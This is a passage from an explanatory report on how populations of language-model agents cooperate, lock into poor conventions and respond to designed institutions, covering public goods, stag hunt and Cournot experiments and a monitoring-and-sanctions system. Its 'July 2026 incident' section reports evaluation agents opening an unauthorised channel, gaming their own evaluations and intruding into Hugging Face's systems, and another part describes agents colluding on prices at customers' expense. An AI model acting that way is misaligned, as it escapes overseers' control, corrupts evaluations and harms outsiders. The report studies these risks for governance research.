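Later experiments in Gürerk's thesis show that information and the type of sanction also matter. When new participants could see how earlier groups had fared, they were more willing to join a group that allowed punishment, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less through punishment. In a group that allowed only rewards, cooperation started fairly high but declined. Contributors mostly rewarded other contributors, which did little to discipline free riders.

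The main result has held up well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria set in advance for membership, contributions and earnings. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose the group with sanctions in the last round, and the difference in earnings was not statistically significant in Oxford or Warsaw. The initial reluctance was less robust, since no laboratory found a significant early preference for the group without sanctions. The replication kept the original costs and group sizes, so it doesn't show whether people would still move if punishment cost more or the population were larger.

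In both studies, the experimenters designed the two sets of rules, and the participants chose between them and did the punishing. The results are therefore evidence that people can choose and enforce a better institution when someone offers it, but not that they would have invented it.

### Language models given the same choice

Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models this choice for 15 rounds in a public goods experiment, with anonymous data from both groups. An agent would average 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. Free riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

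| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-rode | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
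| o1-mini | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Unlike people, who moved into the group with sanctions, the o1-mini agents abandoned it, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. They could see both groups and move between them freely, so visible alternatives and freedom to leave were not enough. They may have lacked variation. All seven agents ran on the same model, and no stubborn minority built a successful group for the others to join. A population of mixed models might have done better, but Piedrahita and colleagues did not test one.

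Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee an improvement either. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning always chose it, but kept contributing about half of their tokens whatever happened. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed at least 15 tokens about two-thirds of the time, yet earned less on average than it would have if nobody had contributed. Punishment must explain the shortfall, since nothing else in the game destroys tokens. The high-reasoning result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

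Teo later tested punishment with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, in groups of four that could not choose between institutions. Adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any size, although it does among people. One reason may be that punishment had less decline to prevent. People's contributions usually fall over repeated rounds without it, but the models' stayed flat or rose. The experiment is a weak test of the 2006 result because it leaves out the movement between groups that made the human population improve.

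### Replacing agents that do badly

An agent deployed by a firm may have no say over where it works, but improvement could still come from users, who can replace an agent that does badly with one that has done well for someone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to favour either its own interests or the group's, then had it describe a strategy in words and turn it into code. Using fixed code let them simulate large groups. It also avoided a known weakness of models that choose move by move, since such a model can fail to notice even that a partner is copying its moves.

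Each of 512 simulated users started with one model and one attitude, selfish or collective. In every generation, the program put their agents into random groups of 4 or 64 to play a repeated game. Each user then looked at one other user's average payoff and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

where $\pi$ is a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, set to 1, measures how strongly users respond to the difference. A user with 0.3 who looks at a user with 0.5 copies that user 55% of the time. In the reverse case, the probability is 45%. Small differences therefore matter only because users make many such comparisons over 2,000 generations.

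This selection favors whatever earns the most for an individual user, which may differ from what is best for the group. In the public goods game, the program doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the group's $n$ agents, so an agent that contributed 1 point got back $2/n$. This was a net loss of 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. A selfish agent therefore earned more than a cooperative one in the same group.

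Cooperation could still spread because users also compared payoffs across groups. Each member of a fully cooperative group earned 2 points per round, compared with 1 in a fully selfish group. If half of all agents are collective, 1 in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective, but a random group of 64 almost never will be. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why collective attitudes survived in smaller groups.

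| Groups of four | Users with a collective attitude at the end | Total payoff, from worst (0%) to best (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 65% |
| Shared resource that can run out | 56% | 91% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 18% | 57% |

In groups of 64, selfish attitudes took over in all three games, and total payoffs were far lower. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Its results depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, but larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes at every response strength Willis and colleagues tried.

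These users could replace their agents but could not choose which other agents theirs would meet. In the 2006 experiment, cooperative people could gather in one group, and free riders who followed them there faced punishment. Selection might work better if users could also choose where their agents operate, for example by moving them to a server with better rules. Incentives also matter, since selection in CoopEval increased cooperation once repetition, mediation or contracts made cooperating advantageous.

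Selection can also use up the variation it depends on. If users keep copying the most successful model, eventually they may all run the same one, and no one can see how an alternative would perform. In the simulation, the model and the attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random in each generation, which kept alternatives available. Real users would have to keep trying unpopular agents, even when that was likely to lose them money.

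## How a bad order becomes locked in

An agent that departs from a convention alone does worse than the agents that keep to it. The loss comes from not matching the others, so it keeps bad conventions in place as well as good ones. Lock-in occurs when an equilibrium persists even though another would be better for the agents or for people affected by what they do.

### A game with a safe option

The standard model of lock-in is the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose the agents of firms A and B can either run a joint schedule for their shared server, which takes effort from both, or each use their own slower machine.

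| | B makes the effort | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the effort | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A plays safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to make the effort, and also for both to play safe. Joint effort therefore needs no sanctions once it exists, which makes the game easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma. But an agent that departs alone from the worse order, in which both play safe, loses 3 points, compared with 1 point for departing alone from joint effort.

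If agents meet at random and a share $p$ of them makes the effort, effort earns $4p$ on average and the safe option earns 3. Effort therefore does at least as well as the safe option only if $p$ is at least 75%. In a population of 100 agents that all play safe, about 75 have to switch together to leave this worse equilibrium, while about 25 are enough to leave the better one, where all make the effort.

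A bad order can become locked in even if no agent is selfish or confused. Every agent may know that joint effort would earn more and still be right to play safe.

Talking helps more here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B earns 3 from playing safe whatever A does, so B gains nothing by tricking A into making the effort. That gives A some reason to believe B's promise. Two agents could probably agree to make the effort with one message each. In CoopEval, even the weaker models cooperated reliably in a stag hunt under most mechanisms. A hundred agents that already play safe have a harder task, because each has to believe that about 75 others will believe the message too.

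### Which order survives rare mistakes

If every agent always chose its best reply, neither equilibrium would ever end. In practice, agents make mistakes, and two papers from 1993 analyzed the long-run effects. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, considered a coordination game repeated with different players. Each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of past play, but occasionally errs. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically spend almost all their time in one equilibrium, which Young called stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar result for a finite population in which successful strategies spread but players sometimes change strategy at random.

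Suppose each agent in the stag hunt plays the best reply to what the others did in the last round, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time, independently of the others. The population leaves an equilibrium when enough agents err in the same round, so the reasoning rests on counting mistakes.

| Agents | Mistakes that end joint effort | Average wait for them | Average wait to escape from playing safe |
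|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 23 rounds | Over 100 billion rounds |
| 40 | 10 | 200 rounds | Over $10^{21}$ rounds |
| 100 | 25 | 76,000 rounds | Over $10^{50}$ rounds |

In the long run, the population plays safe nearly all the time. The waits also grow steeply with the number of agents, because a larger population needs more mistakes at once.

Mistakes favour whichever equilibrium is harder to leave, whether it is good or bad. In games like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Game theorists call it risk-dominant. Here the safe option earns an average of 3 points against such a partner, and effort earns 2. If joint effort earned 7 points instead of 4, effort would be worthwhile once 43% of agents made it, and mistakes would favour the better equilibrium.

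The same calculation is more favourable to reciprocity, because tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once its share exceeds $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is below one half whenever the continuation probability $\delta$ is above 2/3. If these were the only two strategies, rare switches between them would favour tit-for-tat in long relationships and defection in short ones.

All of this assumes that agents make mistakes equally often in both equilibria. Agents that earn 3 points might experiment more than agents that earn 4, which would make the worse order easier to leave. But in a population of 100, if agents err 0.1% of the time under joint effort, they would have to err about 10% of the time when playing safe for the two orders to be equally easy to leave.

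It also matters who deals with whom. Suppose the agents form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. If one neighbour makes the effort and the other plays safe, an agent averages 2 points from effort and 3 from playing safe, so it plays safe. Two adjacent agents that switch to playing safe will therefore keep doing so, and the switch will spread from neighbour to neighbour until joint effort has disappeared, whatever the size of the ring. A block of agents making the effort in a ring where all the others play safe shrinks from its edges.

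Choosing partners has the opposite effect. Two agents that can find each other and agree to make the effort earn 4 points each immediately, so a population can leave the worse order one pair at a time. Something like this happened when people in the public goods experiments moved to the group with sanctions.

### Early choices that decide later ones

According to the theory of stochastic stability, the starting point eventually stops mattering. But when that takes $10^{50}$ rounds, early events may determine everything an observer could ever see. Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of early events. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

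In Arthur's model, people take turns choosing between two technologies, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose half of all firms prefer protocol X for their agents and half prefer protocol Y, each by 2 points. Each earlier adopter adds half a point to a protocol's value. A firm that prefers Y will still choose it while X is only slightly ahead. Once X leads by five adopters, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference for Y, so every later firm chooses X. If firms arrive in random order, it takes 25 arrivals on average for one protocol to get that far ahead, and nobody can predict which one it will be.

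The winner can also be the worse protocol. Suppose instead that X is worth 5 points plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and Y is worth 3 points plus 2 for each. The first firm does best by choosing X, which makes X more valuable to the second, and each later firm also does best by choosing X. The eleventh firm gets 15 points from X, but it would have got 23 from Y if the first ten had chosen Y.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real markets. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little evidence that the rival layout was better. They also thought that when a standard really is much worse, someone can usually make money by organising the switch. This is a serious argument that markets correct themselves, but it holds only if someone can tell what the alternative is worth and collect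 a share of the gain.

Among language-model agents, early moves seem to matter a great deal. The bank in the simulations by Fu and colleagues resembles a stag hunt, because leaving money in it is worthwhile only if enough other depositors do so. In the loan-renewal game, lenders with no way to commit caused 29 defaults, 26 of them before the borrower's first assets matured. Across all games with commitment mechanisms, 82% of runs succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less.

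These last figures are correlations, and runs with early commitments also differed in other ways, including the model used. Even when Fu and colleagues improved the bank's finances, though, it survived only 3 of 20 runs without commitments.

### Sanctions that uphold anything

In the stag hunt, no agent deliberately punishes another. Deliberate sanctions can keep a population in a much worse outcome, including one where every agent would gain if they all dropped the rule at the same time.

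Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled agents that follow a rule, punish those who break it, and also punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy can be evolutionarily stable. This result depends only on how severe the punishment is and how much an agent loses by complying, so the same strategy can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

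Suppose ten agents share a server and have come to expect that each will wait a while before every job. Waiting loses an agent 2 points per round and helps nobody. Any agent can give up half a point to take 1 point from another that does not wait. An agent that stops waiting saves 2 points but loses 9 if all the others punish it, so it keeps waiting. An agent that waits but refuses to punish others risks being punished too. Three agents willing to punish would be enough to keep a fourth waiting, since it would lose 3 points to save 2.

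This useless rule is also very easy to maintain. Once every agent waits, no agent has to punish another, and the group loses only the 20 points per round that waiting uses up. An observer would see orderly agents and almost no conflict.

This leaves open why anyone would punish, which is the second-order problem that Henrich and Boyd (2001) set out to solve. They argue that a slight tendency to copy common behaviour can be enough to keep punishment going. In the experiment with 1,000 agents, language models often showed such a tendency, and it would support a useless rule just as well as a useful one. That last claim is an inference, because the agents in the experiment could not punish each other.

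Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, give another answer, which also offers some protection against useless rules. Cooperators always give up some payoff by cooperating, whereas punishers lose little once breaches are rare, as in the public goods experiments with people. Competition between groups can then preserve punishment even in large groups. In the server example, a group without the waiting rule would earn 2 points more per agent in each round, and might grow while the group with the rule shrinks. But this protection requires several groups with different rules, and there is only one group if all the agents use one platform.

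### Arbitrary rules among learning agents

Raphael Köster and co-authors tested a deliberately pointless rule on agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error, not language models. They moved around a simulated landscape eating berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry.

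Köster and co-authors compared three versions of this world. The first had no rule. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one received a visible mark that allowed others to punish it. The third kept this taboo and added another on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. They earned more overall when the harmless berry was taboo too. The pointless rule gave them more practice at punishing, and once some agents had learned to punish, others learned to follow both rules, including the one that protected them from poison.

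So an arbitrary rule can have a real benefit, because it trains a population to enforce rules, and that skill carries over to rules that matter. The same skill also creates a risk. These agents learned to punish whoever bore the mark, whether the berry was dangerous or harmless. Giving up a harmless berry is a small loss, but a population equally well trained to enforce a harmful rule would be harder to change than one that had never learned to enforce anything.

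The experimenters wrote both taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the result shows that learning agents can come to uphold an arbitrary rule, but not that they would invent one. The danger may be smaller for language models at present, because agents that wrote their own rules in the experiments by Niranjani, Kumar and Tan never proposed costly punishment. The danger would grow if developers trained agents to enforce norms more reliably, which good self-government also seems to require.

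### Users who choose the agents that earn most

The people who pick the agents can also cause lock-in. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copy the choices of more successful users. The results described earlier come from a revised version. The first version, from February 2026, used six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 512 strategies when instructed to be collective and another 512 when instructed to be exploitative. Every game lasted 20 rounds.

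Before simulating any users, Willis and colleagues mixed exploitative and collective strategies in groups of 4 to 256 copies of one model. When exploitative strategies met only each other in the public goods game, Claude's earned the lowest possible payoff, while DeepSeek's still did well. Gemini and GPT groups needed a majority of collective strategies before their payoffs rose above those of a fully exploitative group.

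The GPT strategies also failed in the game where half the group must pay to prevent a disaster. Some assumed a rota, such as agents with even numbers paying in even rounds, although the instructions ruled out any such arrangement. When the other agents did not follow this rota, which existed only in the strategies' own code, these strategies punished them by no longer paying. The results were very poor in groups of 16 or more.

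The simulation started with 512 users and an even mix of models and instructions. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their model and instruction. The rest copied other users and were more likely to copy those who had earned more, and 10% of the copies then changed at random. A run stopped when one combination of model and instruction reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations.

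In groups of 64, exploitative agents finished ahead in every run of all three games. In the public goods game, exploitative Claude agents reached 75% of the population in all 100 runs, after an average of only 14 generations. In groups of four, exploitative agents led in two of the games, and collective agents led only in the game with a shared resource. No combination reached 75% in the small groups, so those results show which agents were ahead when the runs stopped, not a settled state.

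The table gives total payoffs in the last generation on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4, February | Groups of 4, revised | Groups of 64, February | Groups of 64, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 20% | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Disaster | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 73% | 91% | 5% | 15% |

The two versions differ in their models, in what the agents could observe and in how users copied one another. The figures for small groups changed a good deal, and so did the winner. Selfish agents on GPT-5.4 Mini did best in large groups in two of the revised games, so the February result is weak evidence about Claude in particular. Large groups did damage in both versions, and the damage persisted in a check in which each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4.

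The disaster game shows why group size matters so much. Preventing the disaster is worth 2 points to every agent, and an agent that does not contribute keeps 1 point. If nobody contributes, each agent has 1 point, and an agent that contributes alone ends up with nothing. If exactly half contribute, the disaster is prevented and each contributor has 2 points, but would have only 1 if it stopped. Both outcomes are equilibria of a single round, as in the stag hunt. In a group of four, one agent that contributes by mistake makes it worthwhile for a second to join, whereas in a group of 64, 31 agents must already be contributing before another gains by joining. With these payoffs, a large group in which nobody contributes scores about 24% on the scale, close to the 20% and 23% that the simulations produced.

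Losing the shared resource is worse still, because no change of behaviour can bring it back. If all the agents hold back, each earns 2 points per round, or 40 over the game. If they all take as much as they can in the first round, each gets 4 points and the resource is gone.

The public goods game is different because players never gain by contributing in a single round. The poor outcome there is more an ordinary dilemma than a lock-in, and selection among users keeps the population in it.

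The games had a known number of rounds, which discourages reciprocity, and the agents could not talk or make contracts. Willis and colleagues treat their figures as signs of risk rather than forecasts. The finding that newer models did worse in exploitative groups also calls for caution. Willis and colleagues suggest that reasoning may impair cooperation, but DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, was the most robust of the six in the public goods game.

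### Copies that change together

The theory of rare mistakes assumes that agents err independently, which is a poor assumption for agents that run on the same model. In the extreme case, all 100 agents in the stag hunt make the same mistake at the same time in 10% of rounds. The population then switches between the two equilibria about every ten rounds, so neither order is locked in or reliable.

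*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) makes a related objection from within the theory, that stochastic stability can give unrealistic results in games where players can act as coalitions. A coalition of 80 agents that saw the advantage of joint effort could switch to it together. Copies of one model do not need a coalition to do this, since their developer can change all of them with one update.

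An update could therefore break a lock-in that independent agents would never escape. Willis and colleagues make a similar proposal, that developers use training or default instructions to give their models a preference for collective welfare. But users may leave for a rival model that earns them more.

An update could also cause a lock-in, and reversing one can take more developers than causing it. Suppose three models run 40, 30 and 30 of the 100 agents. A faulty update to any one model can end joint effort, because it changes at least 30 agents and about 25 are enough. Restoring joint effort requires all three developers to act, because even the two largest groups total only 70 agents, which is too few. If a single model ran 80 agents, an update to that model alone could cause or repair the damage, but there would be fewer alternatives to compare the model with.

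This is a calculation, and no experiment described here has measured how often copies of a model err together in a population with several owners. Indirect evidence suggests that copies behave alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 cast the same vote on all 60 ballots in Rehm's test of a law for immediate removal. In the bank simulation by Fu and colleagues, every agent in a run used the same model. Without commitments, four of the seven models lost the bank in all five runs, and DeepSeek saved it in all five.

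The game itself could also explain such uniform results. Each withdrawal in a bank run encourages others, so a small difference between models could lead each model to the same outcome in every run. A model that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another, so standardising on a model after one test is risky. DeepSeek agents saved every bank as depositors, but when they were the lenders, the borrower defaulted in all five loan-renewal runs without commitments.

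Committed minorities overturned some conventions in the naming game without any update, but the agents had short memories and lost little by changing letters. Those experiments did not test whether a minority could overturn a rule that agents also enforce with sanctions.

### Rules that settle before anyone looks

Agents can also settle a rule faster than people can discuss it. In the naming game, each agent needed about 30 meetings to reach consensus. Each meeting involves two agents, so a population of 24 would need about 360 meetings. If these took place one at a time and lasted one second each, the agents would reach consensus in about six minutes. The number of meetings is based on measurement, but the speed is an assumption, which is reasonable for software.

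Faster interaction ends a good order sooner, but a bad one can still outlast any practical wait. At one round per second, joint effort among 100 agents with independent mistakes would break down after about 21 hours on average, while playing safe would last far longer than the age of the universe. Speed does help when people step in, since agents that adopt a rule in minutes could also adopt its replacement in minutes.

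People have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. Darius and colleagues distinguish systemic risks that strike suddenly, such as a blackout in an electricity grid run by AI systems, from slow erosion, such as the polarisation that social media can cause. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, agents that handle social welfare gradually begin to implicitly score the people they serve. The victims of this norm would be outside the population of agents, like the customers of sellers whose agents collude.

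Monitoring for breaches would not reveal this kind of order, because the agents follow its rules. A log of the stag hunt would show 100 agents each earning 3 points every round, with no complaints or sanctions. An observer would see a problem only if they knew that each agent could be earning 4.

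## What designed institutions add and where they fail

An arrangement among agents can suit every agent in it and still hurt people outside it. Agents keep to an equilibrium because other agents would respond if they departed from it, for example by retaliating, refusing the next deal or leaving. Outsiders usually can't respond in these ways, so their losses don't affect where the agents settle. This is the strongest reason to design institutions for agents instead of waiting for them to develop their own.

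### Orders that work at someone else's expense

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product and let their agents set the prices. The payoffs are the same as in the server game, but cooperating now means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other firm. If both keep prices high, each firm gets 2 points instead of the 1 it would get if both undercut, but their customers lose 3 points. The firms gain 2 points in total, so firms and customers together are 1 point worse off.

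The agents can keep prices high by the same methods that sustained cooperation on the server. Grim trigger works if the continuation probability is at least 1/2, two FairBots would keep prices high in a single round, and a contract that charges 2 points for undercutting makes it unprofitable. If a fault makes one agent cut its price, generous tit-for-tat soon brings the high price back, at the customers' expense.

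Customers who can buy elsewhere have some influence, because lost sales reduce the firms' payoffs. In this example, high prices stop benefiting the firms once each loses more than 1 point of sales per round. But if A and B are the only sellers, customers may have nowhere else to buy.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* that agents can each pursue their assigned goal faithfully and still end up colluding when they interact. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem. They conclude that developers should also govern the whole population of agents while it runs, by changing what agents gain and lose from their choices.

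### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. According to Törnberg, who draws on reports by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR, the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it. They shared discoveries, divided tasks and developed common conventions. Together they achieved results that isolated agents probably would not have. They also adopted aims that nobody had assigned them. They organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. To learn about the evaluation system, about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

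The agents had coordinated well without a designer. But Hugging Face had no say in their conventions and no role in the interaction that would have let it punish them. About 500 agents stayed out of the intrusion but did not prevent it.

The incident is also evidence against designed governance. OpenAI ran the whole evaluation and could set any rules it liked, yet its isolation rule failed. Agents working on cybersecurity tasks may be more likely than others to look for ways around a restriction. The case shows that agents can organize themselves effectively in ways that harm outsiders, but it doesn't show that a designed institution would have stopped them.

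### A market under three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether an institution can restrain agents whose cooperation might harm customers. Their experiment, published in January 2026, used a model of competition named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Two firms each decide how much to produce of two products, and the price of each product falls as the total quantity $Q$ rises:

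$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

These numbers come from a 2024 study by R. Y. Lin and co-authors, which the experiment replicates. One firm can make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each makes some of both products. But each can earn more by making only its cheaper product and leaving the other to its rival, an arrangement called market division. The agents could not communicate, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and kept notes for themselves.

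Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured division in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how far one firm dominates a product, and is the sum of the squared market shares $s_i$. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how far a firm specialises, and is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its two quantities divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

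They compared each measure with its value under competition and sorted the runs into five tiers, from 0 for no evidence of collusion to 4 for severe collusion. A run counted as severe if, for example, the CV was more than 150% above its competitive value. The table below applies these definitions to three patterns of production. In the last pattern, which Lin and co-authors often observed, each firm makes about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

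| | Competition | Full division | 80 units and 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,438 |
| HHI | 0.54 | 1 | 0.89 |
| CV | 0.27 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The firms played under three sets of rules. In the first, only the market's own rules applied. In the second, every prompt included a written ban on coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms. Nothing enforced this ban. In the third, software monitored the market and penalised firms.

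### How a governance graph works

The third arm used a governance graph, a public diagram of every status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses.

| Status | Consequence | How a firm returns to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice, with no financial penalty | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Stops dividing the market, or spends a credit |
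| Suspended | Cannot produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation after spending a credit | The period ends without further concerns |

Before the first round, the software publishes a file called the manifest, which contains the graph, the size of each penalty and the rules for moving between statuses. Each round then has five steps:

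1. Each firm's agent reads a notice that gives its own status and its rival's, the penalties in force and what it must do to recover.
2. The agents choose their quantities. The software does not change these choices, except that a suspended firm produces nothing.
3. A program called the Oracle searches the public market data for signs of collusion. It looks for firms that change their quantities together, quantities that stay unusually similar, a firm that dominates a product and a firm that specialises. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
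4. If the data cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, checks whether the manifest allows the proposed change of status. If so, it applies the change and records it in a log that can be added to but not edited.
5. The market sets prices, and the agents update their notes.

Firms that show two clean rounds in a row can earn a credit, which lowers a later fine by one level. This gives a fined firm a reason to change its behavior instead of hiding it.

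As in the server game, sanctions deter a breach only if the probability of a penalty times its size exceeds the gain. Full division earns a firm 356 more per round than competition. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it removes the gain if it applies in at least 56% of rounds. The highest fine takes all 1,800 and needs to apply in only about 20% of rounds. Penalties also have to outweigh the profit firms make by colluding before any sanction starts. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5.

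### What the sanctions changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. They ran each pairing 15 times in every arm.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
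| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| HHI above its competitive value | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Highest CV above its competitive value | 137% | 125% | 27% |

Cohen's $d$ expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread within each group, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Compared with having no rules, sanctions had an effect of 1.28 on the tier, 1.05 on the HHI and 1.51 on the CV. Compared with the written ban, the effects were 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50. The averages and spreads in the paper imply effects of only about 0.1 to 0.2 for the ban, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with the ban than without it. The average tier fell under sanctions in all six pairings, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairings.

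The experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Firms in the third arm read a new notice every round telling them to diversify, while firms in the second arm read the same general text throughout. An arm with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines added. The designers had also chosen this institution from several candidates after trial runs, although the reported results come from new runs.

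The sanctions also worked more by repeated punishment than by threat. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines and was still classed as penalised, although its last fine was in round 11.

A more serious problem is that the tiers measure market division rather than harm to customers. When each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the tier is severe, but the firms produce so much that the price is 57.5, lower than the 63.3 customers would pay under competition. Diversifying also wastes resources, because every unit that moves from the cheaper producer to the other firm costs 10 more to make. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sanctions can change how agents behave where a written ban could not, but weaker evidence that sanctions protect outsiders.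 Showing that they do would require data on prices.

### Older designs and Ostrom's principles

The Oracle and the Controller derive from earlier work on normative multi-agent systems, in which software explicitly represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions. From about 2001, researchers in this field built electronic institutions, which define the roles agents can take, the scenes in which they meet and the messages they may send in each scene. In an electronic auction house, for example, an agent in the buyer role could bid only during the bidding scene. These rules do not depend on how an agent makes its decisions, so an institution can admit agents from different owners.

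Designers of such systems can use regimentation, which makes breaking a rule impossible, or enforcement, which detects and penalises violations. The auction house uses regimentation if its software rejects a bid outside the bidding scene, whereas the fines in the Cournot market are enforcement. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes regimentation for agents that control heating and other equipment in buildings. A simulation of the building would check each command before it reached the equipment and block any that broke a rule.

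Ghoroghi also notes that a 2012 study by Pitt and co-authors turned Ostrom's design principles into rules that software can run. Ostrom set out these eight principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990), after studying communities that had long managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The principles could apply to the three firms' shared server as follows.

| Principle | Example on the shared server |
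|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the agents that may use the server |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Longer slots for firms that pay more of the upkeep |
| A say for those affected by the rules | Each firm votes on changes to the rota |
| Monitoring | A log that every firm can check |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a lost slot, then suspension |
| Accessible ways to resolve disputes | Quick rulings on whether a job was urgent |
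| Recognition of the right to organise | The server's operator accepts a rota that the firms agree on |
| Nested layers for larger systems | Local rotas within rules for the whole data centre |

The institution in the Cournot market had clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. Its rules also used a format that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford, which states whom a rule covers, what it requires, when it applies and what happens after a breach. But the firms had no say in the rules, and the graph included no way to appeal.

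Ostrom's principles mainly help the users of a resource govern themselves. Firms that followed all eight could still run a cartel, with members, monitors, votes and graduated penalties for undercutting the agreed price. Protecting customers requires additional rules, such as giving customers a vote or limiting what members may agree to.

### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg adds human authority over the purposes agents serve. He derives seven principles from research on institutions, organisations and the production of knowledge, and illustrates them with scientific publishing by research agents.

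| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents use shared resources without contributing | Submitting a paper uses up credits earned by reviewing others |
| Accountable authority | Those in charge may be biased or abuse their power | Editors keep their role by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One decision serves conflicting aims | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, separately from its importance |
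| Independent perspectives | Agents on similar models make the same errors | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing others' |
| Criticism and correction | Errors spread as agents build on earlier work | The journal rewards replications and links corrections to later papers |
| Human direction | Agents pursue aims that nobody authorised | People set research goals, and agents choose the methods |
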